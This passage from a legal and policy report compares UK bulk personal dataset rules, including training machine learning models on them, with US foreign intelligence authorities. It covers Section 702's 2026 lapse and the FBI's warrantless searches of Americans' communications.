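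Individual authorisations also last 12 months and can cover later versions of the same dataset. In an urgent case, an official can act before a Commissioner has decided, but the Commissioner must decide within three working days. The 2024 Act also extended the duration of ordinary Part 7 warrants from six months to 12.

In *PI response to Home Office consultation on codes of practice*, Privacy International objected that the "low privacy" category contradicts long-standing principles of privacy law and omits safeguards that the European Convention on Human Rights requires. The government says in the code that a reasonable expectation of privacy is the accepted test of whether Article 8 applies. But in *Rotaru v. Romania* (2000), the European Court of Human Rights held that even public information can fall within private life when the authorities systematically collect and store it. Part 7A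 can accommodate this ruling if officials consider what a compiled dataset reveals as well as whether each item in it was public.

While the bill was before Parliament, the House of Lords Constitution Committee wanted members debating it to have access to the relevant code. The Home Office replied in a letter to the committee, *Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Bill* (2023), that it had published draft excerpts on 5 December, ahead of the Lords committee stage. Members could then see how officials were likely to apply the factors, but this guidance did not become part of the Act.

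### Training machine learning models

The *Bulk personal datasets* code allows officials to consider how the agency will use a dataset when deciding whether it falls within Part 7A. A dataset that would not routinely qualify may do so if the agency will use it only for "capability development", such as building and testing machine learning models. The reasoning seems to be that people lose less privacy when a program learns general patterns from their data than when an analyst looks them up.

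In discussing the draft of this passage, IPCO accepted that the intended use is relevant, but not that training a model necessarily points to a low expectation of privacy. It thought the use might suggest the opposite, depending on the model's purpose. The same million posts could train one model to translate slang and another to infer people's political sympathies, and the people who wrote them would have much more reason to object to the second. The final code kept the passage.

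The Act's wording also gives some reason for caution, because the test concerns the nature of the dataset and none of the five factors mentions its future use. But officials must consider all the circumstances, and the Act expressly allows a category to refer to the use of the data. A category for research and capability development is therefore possible, though the agency would need separate authority to use the datasets in it for anything else.

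That restriction applies to the dataset, but the code has no equivalent rule for a model trained on it. When an agency no longer has grounds to keep the data, it must destroy all copies, extracts and summaries. It is unclear whether a trained model counts as any of these.

### Datasets that stay with a third party

An agency may prefer to search a database without copying it. Part 7B, which the *Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Act 2024* also added, covers this kind of access "whether on payment or otherwise". If a credit reference company let MI5 search its files, for example, MI5 would need a warrant under the double lock. MI5 would need further authority under Part 7 or 7A to keep any bulk dataset it found there.

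IPCO expected the warrant requirement to start in April 2025 and identified two difficulties. An agency may know little about the data it is asking to search, because someone else holds it. Inspectors may also be unable to audit the searches, because a log on the company's system could reveal whom the agency was investigating. Not copying the database benefits privacy, but checks on how officials search it may therefore be weaker.

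### A scraped set of social media posts

Suppose GCHQ buys 100 million public posts by three million users from a company that scraped them from a social network. Most of the users are of no intelligence interest, so the posts form a bulk personal dataset. The company is British, so GCHQ has three months to decide whether to keep the dataset. Two officials then consider whether it falls under Part 7A. The code's hypothetical examples don't include social media posts.

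| Factor | The code's example | The case for Part 7A | The case for a Part 7 warrant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nature of the data | A public telephone directory | Users wrote the posts for anyone to read | The posts reveal beliefs, illnesses and friendships |
| Made public by the people concerned | Survey answers whose authors expected publication | Users chose a public setting | Many posts describe or picture other people |
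| Editorial control | News articles | The network removes some harmful material | No editor checked the posts |
| Widely known | Data disclosed in legal proceedings | Some posts reached millions of readers | Most reached a few dozen |
| Already in use | A dataset common in industry or academia | Researchers have long studied posts from this network | Nobody has used this particular collection before |

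The first official has a serious argument on the second factor, since most people who wrote the posts chose to publish them. The third factor clearly favours the second official. How the other factors apply depends on whether the officials assess the posts one at a time or as a collection that GCHQ can search by name.

Officials must also consider sensitive material. The *Bulk personal datasets* code states that a Part 7A dataset is highly unlikely to contain particularly sensitive information, such as a substantial proportion of sensitive personal data. But it accepts that a large dataset may contain a relatively small amount of more private material, because checking every record may not be feasible. If two per cent of the posts in a dataset of 100 million discuss their writers' health or politics, officials could disagree about whether those two million posts are a small amount.

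Which official is right could depend on how GCHQ intends to use the posts. If it wants only to train a translation model, the first official has a reasonable case, though IPCO's caution still applies. If analysts will search the posts for named people, the second has the better argument, because people who post publicly don't necessarily expect an intelligence agency to keep a searchable archive of everything they post. GCHQ might then need a specific warrant rather than a class warrant, since political opinions count as sensitive personal data.

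The categories already in place determine who resolves the disagreement. If a Judicial Commissioner has approved a category that covers public social media posts, the authorising official can proceed without a Commissioner's approval, although the code suggests seeking it when a case is novel or contentious. If no approved category covers the posts, a Commissioner reviews whether the test applies. If the Commissioner refuses approval, GCHQ can take the decision to the Investigatory Powers Commissioner and, if that fails, apply for a Part 7 warrant.

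The assessment can also change later. If an analyst finds that the company included posts from private accounts, GCHQ must consider whether that part of the dataset still meets the test. If it doesn't, GCHQ must stop using that part as soon as reasonably practicable and either delete it or seek a Part 7 warrant for it.

### Use of Part 7A since October 2024

Shortly before Part 7A took effect, the agencies showed IPCO some draft applications for category authorisations. IPCO raised concerns about how the drafts defined the categories, but did not publish the definitions. Its statistics for 2024, when the regime operated for only 11 weeks, do not include the number of Part 7A authorisations.

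Public knowledge of how the agencies use AI also remains limited. In November 2026 Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies* concluded that the agencies were "likely" using it for tasks such as summarising, translating and profiling.

The agencies must keep more detailed records for IPCO, including how many datasets they authorised without prior judicial approval. That number would measure how often category authorisations replace a judge's decision on the individual dataset. Ministers must also report to the Intelligence and Security Committee on the categories. The first report may cover up to two years from October 2024, so the committee might not receive it until after October 2026.

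## How the US collects foreign intelligence data

The United States divides foreign intelligence collection among three authorities, whereas Britain sets out its bulk powers in one statute. Which US authority applies depends mainly on where the agency collects and whom it targets. Title I of FISA covers surveillance of particular people and organisations inside the country and requires a court order for each. Section 702 covers foreigners abroad whose communications pass through US companies, and a court approves the rules once a year but not the individual targets. Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan issued in 1981, covers most of the rest, chiefly collection abroad, and no court approves that collection.

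| | FISA Title I | Section 702 | Executive Order 12333 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical collection | Tapping a suspected spy's phone in Washington | Obtaining a foreigner's emails from a US provider | Intercepting radio, satellite and cable traffic abroad |
| Who approves each target | The FISA Court | The agency | The agency |
| What the agency must establish | Probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent | A reasonable belief that the target is a foreigner abroad who is likely to have or share foreign intelligence | A foreign intelligence purpose that fits the government's priorities |
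| Does it allow bulk collection? | No | No, as US officials define bulk | Yes, for limited purposes |
| Estimated targets in 2025 | 606, including other orders based on probable cause | 349,823 | Not published |

The numbers come from the *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the US intelligence agencies.

### Individual orders under Title I

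The government needs the Attorney General's approval and then a FISA Court order to tap a suspected spy's phone. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026), the application must identify or describe the target, set out sworn facts, and explain how long the surveillance will last and how the agency will protect information about Americans. The judge hears only the government's side. The facts must establish probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent, and that the target is using, or about to use, the phone or account to be monitored.

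The court can reject an application that does not meet the requirement concerning the phone or account. In January 2025 it refused to let the FBI use a classified technique because the government had not shown probable cause for each of the places it wanted to monitor. The Attorney General can authorise up to a year of surveillance without a court order if it is limited to channels that only foreign powers use, such as a dedicated line between an embassy and its capital, and is unlikely to pick up Americans' communications.

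The 606 targets in 2025 included 49 US persons. The total also covers physical searches and surveillance of Americans abroad, so the government monitored the communications of fewer than 606 people under Title I alone.

### Why Congress created Section 702

By the 2000s many foreigners used American email services, and the government needed individual orders to obtain some of their messages from companies in the United States. After the attacks of September 2001, President George W. Bush's administration began collecting some international communications without the FISA Court's approval. This programme became public in 2005, and the administration then asked the court to authorise it.

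The Congressional Research Service reports that in January 2007 the court let the government decide whether there was probable cause to link someone in a conversation to al-Qaeda. In May the court again required the government to get approval for each target. Officials complained that this used too many resources and left an "intelligence gap". Congress passed a temporary law that August and replaced it in July 2008 with a statute that included Section 702.

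### Certification and court review

Each year the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence submit certifications to the FISA Court that describe categories of intelligence the agencies want. By 2025 the court had approved four: foreign governments and related entities, terrorism, weapons of mass destruction, and the international drug trade. Congress made the drug certification possible in 2024 by expanding FISA's definition of foreign intelligence to include the production, distribution and financing of drugs that drive overdose deaths.

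The certifications come with procedures for choosing targets, for minimisation (the rules on keeping, using and sharing Americans' information) and for searching the data. The court decides whether these procedures comply with the statute and the Fourth Amendment, and also considers how well the agencies followed earlier versions. It does not approve individual targets, so a judge can authorise a year of terrorism collection without knowing whose emails the agencies will read.

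The court's review can still change the agencies' procedures. In February 2025 the court rejected the first application for a drugs certification because the NSA's and CIA's procedures did not specify the stricter standard for Americans. Information about an American must be necessary to a foreign intelligence purpose, while information about a foreigner need only relate to one. The agencies amended their procedures, and the court approved the certification in April.

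### Choosing a target

Suppose an NSA analyst wants to read the emails of an engineer in Karachi who may be supplying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst must have reason to believe that the engineer is a non-US person outside the United States, and must expect the account to yield intelligence that falls within a certification. The analyst writes down the facts behind each judgement. The NSA then "tasks" the email address, meaning that the agency starts collecting communications to and from that address.

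The engineer doesn't have to be a suspect. A shipping clerk who knows nothing about weapons could also be a target if the clerk's emails are likely to reveal where the parts went. This is the main practical difference from Title I, under which the clerk would have to be an agent of a foreign power. Justice Department lawyers review every NSA targeting decision after it is made. The government must report any mistake they find to the court and to Congress, even when the person affected is a foreigner.

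### Collecting from companies and cables

The government obtains the data by serving directives on US companies. A directive requires a company to help with the programme, and the government then supplies selectors as it chooses targets. The company can challenge the directive before the FISA Court, and the government can ask the same court to enforce it. A company that still refuses risks being held in contempt.

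Most of the data comes from companies that provide services such as email. The Snowden documents called this collection PRISM, and officials now call it downstream. The FBI sends the engineer's address to the provider, receives the communications in the account and passes them to the NSA. Other agencies can receive some of the results. The FBI keeps data only from targets relevant to its own full national security investigations. In 2025 these were about 3 per cent of all targets, or roughly 10,600.

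Upstream collection takes place on the internet's main cables, with the help of the companies that run them. In an October 2011 opinion, later declassified, Judge John Bates of the FISA Court put it at about 9 per cent of the internet communications collected under Section 702. It caused more legal trouble than that share suggests, because equipment on a cable sometimes captures a bundle of messages, such as the contents of an inbox page, when only one of them involves the target. Bates estimated that upstream collection was picking up as many as 56,000 purely domestic communications a year.

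Some of these came from "abouts" collection, in which the NSA took messages that merely mentioned a target's selector. The NSA could have collected a message between two people in Ohio because it contained the engineer's email address, even if neither was in contact with him. The NSA stopped the practice in 2017. The law still allowed the agency to restart it after notifying Congress, until the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act banned it without exceptions in 2024.

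### The growing number of targets

Section 702 had an estimated 89,138 targets in 2013, the first year for which the government published an estimate. The number has risen every year since except 2020, when it fell slightly, which ODNI thinks was partly due to the pandemic. The estimate was 268,590 in 2023, 291,824 in 2024 (up about 9 per cent) and 349,823 in 2025 (up about 20 per cent).

The figure counts targets, not people. A target can be a group or a company, but the agencies also count each selector as a separate target until they learn that the same person uses several, so someone with three email addresses may be counted three times. This probably affects the total more than the trend, since the counting method has stayed the same. ODNI attributes changes to general factors such as world events and new technology, which don't explain why growth accelerated in 2025. The new drugs certification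 may have contributed.

### A wider definition of service provider

Only an "electronic communication service provider" has to comply with a directive. Until 2024 the term mainly covered phone companies, email and cloud services, and other communications companies with access to people's messages. In 2022 the FISA Court ruled that one company, whose name remains secret, did not fit the definition, and the FISA appeals court agreed in 2023. The New York Times later reported that the dispute concerned a data centre.

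Congress responded by adding any other service provider with access to equipment "that is being or may be used to transmit or store" communications. It excluded entities that serve primarily as homes, hotels and similar public accommodation, restaurants, or community facilities such as libraries and hospitals. These exclusions suggest how broad the basic wording is. They do not cover an office landlord whose basement contains the tenants' network equipment.

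The Justice Department promised in April 2024 to use the new wording only for the type of company involved in the court case. Congress did not write that promise into the statute, so a later administration could drop it. The change does not let the agencies target anyone new, but critics such as Senator Ron Wyden feared that a small business that could not pick out one person's messages would have to give the NSA access to the equipment. They worried that the public would then depend on the agency to take only what it was allowed to.

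### Minimisation, masking and retention

If the engineer in Karachi writes to a cousin in Chicago, the NSA collects the cousin's side of the correspondence too. Minimisation procedures generally allow an agency to keep and share information about the cousin only if it is foreign intelligence, is needed to understand foreign intelligence, or is evidence of a crime. They also normally require staff to destroy a purely domestic communication once they recognise it as one.

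These rules depend heavily on an analyst looking at the message. Until an analyst has assessed whether it contains foreign intelligence, the message is "unminimised" and can remain in the database in full. The agencies do not have to search their holdings for Americans' messages to delete. They may also search the unminimised data for a particular American, under separate rules that have caused most of the political dispute over Section 702.

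Masking applies when an agency writes a report. The agency would refer to the cousin as "a US person" instead of by name. The agency can leave the name in if the intelligence makes little sense without it. Otherwise, an official who receives the report can ask the agency to reveal the name, but must show a need to know it.

The NSA revealed 24,487 US persons' identities from Section 702 reports in 2025 in response to other agencies' requests, up from 12,873 in 2024. ODNI attributes the rise to a single report about foreign hackers trying to break into critical US infrastructure. Companies count as US persons, so agencies may well have wanted the names to warn the victims.

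The NSA can generally keep unreviewed communications for five years after the relevant certification expires. An email it collected in April 2026, under a certification that runs to March 2027, could stay in its database unread until March 2032. This limit doesn't apply to material an analyst has identified as foreign intelligence. The NSA can also keep encrypted messages for longer, in case it learns to read them.

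### The repeal of 12 June 2026

Congress has never made Section 702 permanent. The 2024 Act extended it to 20 April 2026, and Congress then moved the deadline to 12 June. CBS News' *Senate fails to extend FISA surveillance program as deadline nears* (2026) reported that another extension failed in a Senate procedural vote on 5 June, when seven Republicans joined Democrats. According to Sledge, Democratic support had collapsed after President Trump chose Bill Pulte, a mortgage official and political ally, as temporary head of ODNI. Section 702 and the rest of FISA's Title VII were automatically repealed when the deadline passed.

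Collection continued because a transition clause in the 2008 statute keeps any "order, authorization, or directive" already issued under Title VII in effect until it expires. The FISA Court had approved new certifications on 17 March 2026, which last up to a year, so the agencies can continue collecting until 17 March 2027. The certifications cover categories of intelligence rather than named people, which apparently lets the agencies keep adding targets.

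According to the Congressional Research Service, companies have a weak argument that the repeal freed them from their directives. The clause preserves the directives and the companies' protection from lawsuits, and the FISA Court can still enforce compliance. The court considered similar wording in 2008, after the temporary law of 2007 had expired, and concluded that it could still order a company to comply.

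The repeal has already reduced the protection of Americans abroad. Sections 703 and 704, which were also in Title VII, required the government to get an individual court order before targeting an American abroad. Section 704 orders last no more than 90 days, so any in force at the repeal should have expired by about 10 September 2026. FISA's older titles still apply to much of what the agencies collect inside the United States. For collection overseas, the main remaining rule is in Executive Order 12333, which requires the Attorney General, rather than a judge, to find probable cause that the American is an agent of a foreign power. Americans abroad had much the same protection before 2008.

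### What happens after March 2027

If Congress passes nothing, the FISA Court cannot approve another certification, because its power to do so ended with Title VII. The government would generally have to seek a Title I order for each target. It could probably meet the standard for a foreign official or a known terrorist, but not for the shipping clerk. Even for the targets who qualify, the number of orders needed would be daunting. Section 702 had almost 580 times as many targets in 2025 as all orders based on probable cause combined.

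The agencies could collect some of the same communications abroad under Executive Order 12333. In early June, two Republican committee chairs, Senators Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley, urged the administration to look for alternatives and, if necessary, draft an executive order to fill the gap. The legality of such an order would be uncertain inside the United States, because under Title I the procedures in FISA and the criminal wiretapping laws are the exclusive means of conducting electronic surveillance there unless Congress expressly provides otherwise.

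Supporters of renewing Section 702 want to act before the new Congress, with Democratic majorities in both houses, meets in January 2027. Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, reported that Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, hoped to attach renewal to the annual defence authorisation bill, which Congress almost always passes. Representative Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, also wants to finish in 2026, and warned that renewal early in 2027 would produce "a very different 702". Wyden, who expects the next Congress to be more favourable to reform, opposes renewal in 2026 without major changes.

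Bills before Congress include H.R. 8035, which would extend Section 702 unchanged, and S. 3893, which would require a warrant to search the data for information about Americans and narrow the definition of a service provider. More than 25 civil society groups wrote to Congress on 12 November opposing any renewal through the defence bill, arguing that it would avoid a proper debate.

The heads of ODNI, the Justice Department and the CIA have told Congress that delay would endanger lives. The government also says that more than 60 per cent of the President's daily intelligence briefing relies on Section 702 information. That is good evidence that the programme is useful, but it doesn't show how much of the information the agencies could have obtained in other ways, or that they would lose much of it if searches required a warrant.

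Members are also deciding without a public account of how the programme has worked recently. The FISA Court's March 2026 opinion remains secret, although Wyden (2026) told fellow senators in June that it described "serious abuses" affecting Americans. On 24 November, the privacy group EPIC sued ODNI for the opinion. House and Senate negotiators had not agreed by 18 November whether to include renewal in the defence bill, and *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) still listed the question as open on 4 December.

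### Bulk collection under Executive Order 12333

The NSA works under procedures that the Attorney General approves when it uses Executive Order 12333 to intercept a satellite link between two foreign ministries or to copy traffic from a cable in another country. Congress can ask questions about these procedures, but it did not write them.

The order allows bulk collection, and the Snowden documents give some idea of its scale at the time. The Washington Post reported in December 2013 that the NSA was gathering nearly five billion records a day on the locations of mobile phones worldwide. In 2014 The Intercept described a system that recorded virtually every mobile phone call in the Bahamas and stored the audio for up to 30 days. These reports are more than ten years old, and the government publishes no statistics that would show whether collection has since grown or shrunk.

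In 2013 the Post also reported that the NSA and GCHQ were tapping private links between the overseas data centres of Google and Yahoo. Within the United States, both companies were already handing over targets' communications under Section 702, which required the NSA to supply a selector for each foreign target and follow procedures that a court had reviewed. Abroad, the NSA could copy data flowing between the companies' own machines without doing either.

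This data also includes Americans' communications, because Americans talk to people overseas and companies store and route data around the world. The agencies minimise what they collect incidentally. Since January 2017 the NSA has been able to share unminimised data from this collection with other intelligence agencies that agree to protective rules. In 2014 Congress set a general five-year limit on keeping communications, which also applies under the executive order. The limit has broad exceptions, including for encrypted messages and for communications in which all the parties appear to be foreigners.

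### The limits in Executive Order 14086

President Biden's 2022 order added restrictions on signals intelligence wherever the agencies collect it. They must prefer targeted collection. They may collect in bulk only if they cannot reasonably obtain the information they need for an intelligence priority in a targeted way, and they must use technical measures to limit what they take. They may then use the data only for six purposes:

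1. countering terrorism and hostage-taking;
2. countering foreign espionage, sabotage and assassination;
3. countering weapons of mass destruction;
4. countering cyber threats;
5. protecting US and allied personnel;
6. countering international crime, including sanctions evasion.

The order also bans collecting any signals intelligence for certain purposes, such as suppressing dissent or disadvantaging people because of their race, gender or religion. Agencies may keep a foreigner's personal information only if they could keep comparable information about an American. People in approved countries can complain through a special review process, whose final stage is the Data Protection Review Court, a body inside the executive branch.

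Two provisions loosen the limits on bulk data. The President can add to the six purposes, and can keep an addition secret if publishing it would endanger national security. The bulk restrictions also don't apply when an agency briefly gathers data without selectors to support the first technical phase of a targeted operation, provided it then deletes the data. A system that briefly copies a cable's traffic to search for one email address could fall within this exception.

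ODNI notes that the PCLOB reviewed the agencies' new policies in September 2025 and found that they met the order's requirements. This is stronger evidence that the agencies wrote the right rules than that they follow them, because no court approves a bulk operation in advance and outsiders cannot see how often an agency decides that targeted collection would not be enough.

### Bulk phone records under Section 215

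The US government has also collected data in bulk inside the United States. Section 215 of the USA PATRIOT Act, which Congress passed after the 2001 attacks, let the FBI obtain business records "relevant" to a terrorism investigation. In 2006 the FISA Court accepted that practically all the call records of major phone companies were relevant, because the NSA needed the whole set to find connections it could not identify in advance. The court renewed its orders about every 90 days. The companies delivered new records daily, and the NSA kept them for five years.

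An analyst could not browse the records freely. A search had to begin with a "seed", a phone number for which there was reasonable suspicion of a link to a terrorist group. The NSA's own officials usually decided whether the suspicion was good enough. The analyst then used contact chaining, which finds the numbers in contact with the seed, the numbers in contact with those, and so on. Until 2014 the rules allowed three steps. If each number has 100 contacts that have not already appeared, the chain grows like this:

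| Step | New numbers | Total, excluding the seed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 100 × 100 = 10,000 | 10,100 |
| 3 | 10,000 × 100 = 1,000,000 | 1,010,100 |

So a single suspicion could bring in the records of about a million phones. Real chains would often be smaller, because friends share many contacts, but a number that thousands of people call, such as an airline's, could make one much larger. The NSA put the results in a separate database that analysts could search without a new suspicion. The PCLOB calculated in January 2014 that this database could hold records involving more than 120 million numbers, assuming only 75 contacts for each number and about 300 seeds a year. President Obama cut the chain to two steps that month, which reduces the total in the example by 99 per cent. He also generally required the court to approve each seed.

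The programme's results were poor for its size. The PCLOB examined the government's cases and found none involving a threat to the United States in which the records had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. In one case the records had arguably helped to identify an unknown suspect, a San Diego taxi driver who sent money to the Somali group al-Shabaab, but the board thought the FBI might have found him anyway. A separate panel appointed by Obama concluded in December 2013 that the information had not been essential to preventing attacks and that investigators could readily have obtained it with ordinary orders. Two of the PCLOB's five members disagreed with its recommendation to end the programme. They thought the records could help investigators to rule out domestic links quickly after an attack, a benefit not measured by counting foiled plots.

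Anderson later judged Britain's bulk phone records much more favourably. The difference may be due partly to how the agencies used their records. The NSA could search its records only for links to terrorism, and the FBI could already get a suspect's records from phone companies. MI5 used its data more widely. Neither finding shows whether such a database is worthwhile in general.

A federal appeals court ruled in May 2015 that Section 215 had never authorised the programme, because Congress could not have meant "relevant" to cover everyone's calls. The USA FREEDOM Act followed in June, and bulk collection ended on 29 November. Under the Act, phone companies kept the records, and the NSA obtained those within two steps of contact from a court-approved seed. Even so, it received about 434 million records in 2018 from orders concerning only 11 targets. That year the NSA found that companies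 had sent some records it had no right to receive, and it began deleting everything it had gathered under the system since 2015. It shut the system down in early 2019.

Section 215 expired in March 2020, and Congress has not restored it. FISA's rules on business records returned to what they were before the 2001 attacks. The FBI can now use these rules to seek records only from certain businesses, such as transport companies, hotels and vehicle rental firms. It must also give specific facts suggesting that the person in the records is a foreign power or its agent, which it could not do for an order covering everyone's records.

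## How agencies search Americans' communications without a warrant

The government cannot use Section 702 to target an American, but it can look for an American's communications in the data it has already collected. In the earlier example, the NSA was collecting the emails of an engineer in Karachi, who wrote to a cousin in Chicago. If the FBI also receives the engineer's emails, an agent can search for the cousin's address and read what the two wrote to each other. Officials call this a US-person query, and critics call it a backdoor search because the FBI would normally need a court order to get the cousin's emails from the provider. Section 702 lapsed in June 2026, but the agencies still hold the data and continue to collect more.

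### What counts as a query

FISA defines a query as "the use of one or more terms to retrieve" the unminimised content or metadata of communications from an agency's systems. A term can be a name, a phone number, an email address or a keyword. A search is a US-person query if the term is reasonably likely to identify a US person. Searching for the engineer's address is therefore not a US-person query, even if the results include the cousin's messages. Because the definition refers to "terms", it is harder to apply when someone clicks on a name in a list, or when an AI system searches by meaning.

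The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) sets out the standard for nearly all searches of this data, whether they concern Americans or foreigners. The person searching must intend to find foreign intelligence, have specific facts suggesting that the search is reasonably likely to find it, and avoid retrieving other information unnecessarily. An agent could probably search for the cousin if a shipping record showed the cousin sending parts to Karachi, but a neighbour's vague suspicions would not be enough.

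### Protesters, donors and members of Congress

The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Querying Practices* (2025) traces the FBI's problems with this standard to about 2016, when Justice Department lawyers noticed a rise in improper searches. Many staff involved had misunderstood the rules. The FBI's systems made the problem worse by including Section 702 data in every search by default until 2021, so some agents searched it without realising. Staff could also run "batch jobs", which search for many terms at once under a single justification, so one bad decision could produce thousands of improper searches.

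In 2018 the FISA Court found that the FBI's practices violated both the statute and the Fourth Amendment. The FBI began requiring a written justification for US-person queries, but let users pick one from a menu. The Inspector General lists some of the improper searches that Justice Department lawyers went on to report in 2020 and 2021:

- a batch job on people arrested in connection with the protests of summer 2020;
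- searches for people suspected of taking part in the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021;
- batch jobs on more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign;
- searches for members of Congress.

According to an April 2022 FISA Court opinion, the analyst who searched for the donors said the campaign was a target of foreign influence. The search was deliberate, not a result of default settings. The Justice Department concluded that only eight of the search terms, a very small share, had enough connection to foreign influence to justify the search. In September 2021 the court called the FBI's reading of the standard "unreasonably lenient".

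### Approvals and records since 2024

The FBI tightened its procedures in 2021 and 2022, and the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act of 2024 wrote many of the changes into law. Searches now exclude Section 702 data unless the agent chooses to include it. Before making a US-person query, the agent must write down the specific facts that justify it and get approval from an FBI supervisor or attorney, unless the search could help prevent death or serious injury. The FBI decided to let only attorneys give this approval, and told the DOJ Office of the Inspector General in 2025 that it would keep that policy for the time being.

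Some searches need more senior or specialised approval. The FBI's Deputy Director must approve searches for politicians, political organisations and the media. An FBI attorney must approve searches for religious organisations and every batch job, whatever its size. Political appointees may not take part in approving batch jobs or certain sensitive searches. The Justice Department must then review, within 180 days, every US-person query that the FBI has recorded. But no judge approves any of these searches, and everyone who approves them in advance works for the FBI.

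The NSA and CIA follow the same general standard with different approvals:

| | FBI | NSA | CIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written facts before searching content for an American | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Approval before searching content | An FBI attorney, except in some emergencies | The NSA's legal office | The procedures require only the written facts |
| Searches made only to find evidence of a crime | Only to prevent death or serious injury, or for litigation | No | No |
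| What the published figures count | Different search terms used | Terms approved for content, and each search of metadata alone | Different search terms used |

The FBI's last exception covers cases such as prosecutions where the defence is entitled to see what the government holds. ODNI reports that the FBI made 1,081 US-person queries of this kind in 2025, up from 113 the year before, and opened results from 245 of them. The FBI has reported no improper crime-only searches since the 2024 Act. Earlier assurances were less reliable. In 2021 the FISA Court wrote that a report of no such US-person queries in three months "strains credulity".

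### The fall in FBI searches

The FBI's published figures run from December to November:

| Year to 30 November | US-person search terms | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 119,383 | |
| 2023 | 57,094 | down 52% |
| 2024 | 5,518 | down 90% |
| 2025 | 7,413 | up 34% |

These are counts of search terms, so a person with a name, a passport number and three email addresses could account for five. If several agents search for the same address, the FBI counts it once. Before it removed these duplicates, its figure for 2022 was 204,090. Batch jobs can inflate the count, because if one term in a batch of 50 relates to an American, the FBI's system treats all 50 as US-person queries.

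The other agencies' figures are not directly comparable with the FBI's. In 2025, the NSA, the CIA and the National Counterterrorism Center, which analyses terrorist threats, together used or approved 7,724 US-person terms for searching content, either alone or with metadata. The NSA also made 8,328 searches of metadata alone. The FBI's total looks modest beside these figures, but the FBI has data from only a small share of Section 702 targets.

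The number of FBI searches began to fall before the 2024 Act, though the new approval rules probably explain much of the later drop. Officials disagree about whether the decline is good. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026), which its staff wrote while the board lacked a quorum, suggests that the reforms deter unnecessary searches. But it also reports the government's concern that paperwork, repeated audits and fear of punishment discourage agents from making searches they should make. Despite the new rules, sensitive searches, which concern groups such as politicians, journalists and religious organisations, rose from 227 in 2024 to 839 in 2025.

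Compliance among the recorded searches has also improved. By March 2025 the FISA Court had received reports on 4,732 of the FBI's US-person queries since the 2024 Act, of which 31, or about 0.7 per cent, did not meet the standard. ODNI's *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026) gives a compliance rate of 98.9 per cent. According to the Inspector General, most of the remaining failures were administrative mistakes such as typing errors. However, the Inspector General relied on the Justice Department's judgement of each search, and the department could review only what the FBI had recorded.

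### The Advanced Filter Function

The FBI's main system for this data had a tool called the Advanced Filter Function. A user could choose a case number or a target's account and see a list of "participants", the people who had been in contact with the target. When opened as a menu, the list also showed how often each participant appeared. The user could then select a participant and read that person's communications. An agent looking at the engineer's account could read the cousin's communications this way without typing a name or address.

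On one view, an agent using the tool only sorts messages that were already on the screen. According to the Brennan Center's *FISA Section 702* (2026), Justice Department lawyers learned of the tool in August 2024. The following month, the FISA Court ordered the government to investigate whether using it involved queries.

The department reported on 7 February 2025 that it did. The FISA Court recounts that when a user selected a participant, the system ran a new search of the unminimised data for that person's account, rather than just rearranging the results of an earlier search. The click on the cousin's name was therefore legally a US-person query, and the agent should have written down a justification and obtained approval first.

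The FBI had not treated these clicks as queries, so it did not count them, and the usual audits did not cover them. The department had no historical data, so it could not determine whether the searches had met the standard. It told the FBI to switch the tool off, and the FBI promised to notify the court and explain how it would follow the rules before using it again. On 18 March 2025 the court approved another year of surveillance, finding that the agencies were likely to follow their procedures overall.

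The Brennan Center argues that the real number of US-person queries in 2024 is unknown and probably always will be. It is right about the total, but the hidden searches weren't necessarily numerous or improper. Agents could have used the menu mostly to look at foreigners, or to reread messages they had already found with an approved search. Nobody can check without the missing records, so the figure of 5,518 is best read as the number of searches the FBI recognised as US-person queries. The 2025 figure has the same problem for its first few months, since the FBI's reporting year began in December 2024.

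The FISA Court was also looking into another NSA tool, which let analysts search Section 702 data using identifiers the agency had selected for collection under Executive Order 12333, without checking that each search met the Section 702 standard. The government argued that its internal policies made the two standards equivalent in practice. The court was not fully persuaded, and asked whether an American's identifier could become a search term in this way.

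### The secret ruling of March 2026

The FISA Court addressed filtering tools again when it approved the current certifications in March 2026. Its opinion is still classified, so public accounts rely on press reports. The New York Times, citing a person familiar with the ruling, reported that the FBI, CIA and NSA are not allowed to use filters to examine the communications of particular people who contact foreigners, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation. According to the Brennan Center's summary of the press coverage, the FBI had been using a second tool similar to the one it had switched off, apparently with the Justice Department's approval, and the NSA and CIA had similar tools.

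If these reports are accurate, the 2025 figures for all three agencies are incomplete too. The reports would also point to a dispute over what counts as a query, since the Justice Department had concluded a year earlier that the first tool produced queries. The reports don't show how often anyone used the tools to read an American's messages. Representative Thomas Massie, a Republican who read the opinion, wrote in April that it "raises serious concerns" about the FBI.

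The law requires the government to declassify and publish significant FISA Court opinions. VPNLab's *Senators: US is illegally hiding a secret FISA court ruling* (2026) cites the administration's commitment to review such opinions for release within 180 days, a period that ended on 13 September. Senators Ron Wyden and Adam Schiff wrote to the Director of National Intelligence and the Attorney General, asking them to explain the delay and name the officials responsible by 6 November. Laperruque's *Why is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* (2026) also accused the administration of breaking the law. EPIC sued after ODNI failed to respond to a request for the opinion in October.

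### Whether the Fourth Amendment requires a warrant

The government mainly argues against a warrant on the grounds that it already has the data. ODNI describes a query as a basic step in reviewing lawfully collected information, and points out that it gathers nothing new. An analyst who is allowed to read all of the engineer's emails would see the cousin's messages anyway, so it seems odd to require a warrant to find them faster. A search can also spare someone further investigation, for example by showing that a traveller only shares a name with a suspected terrorist.

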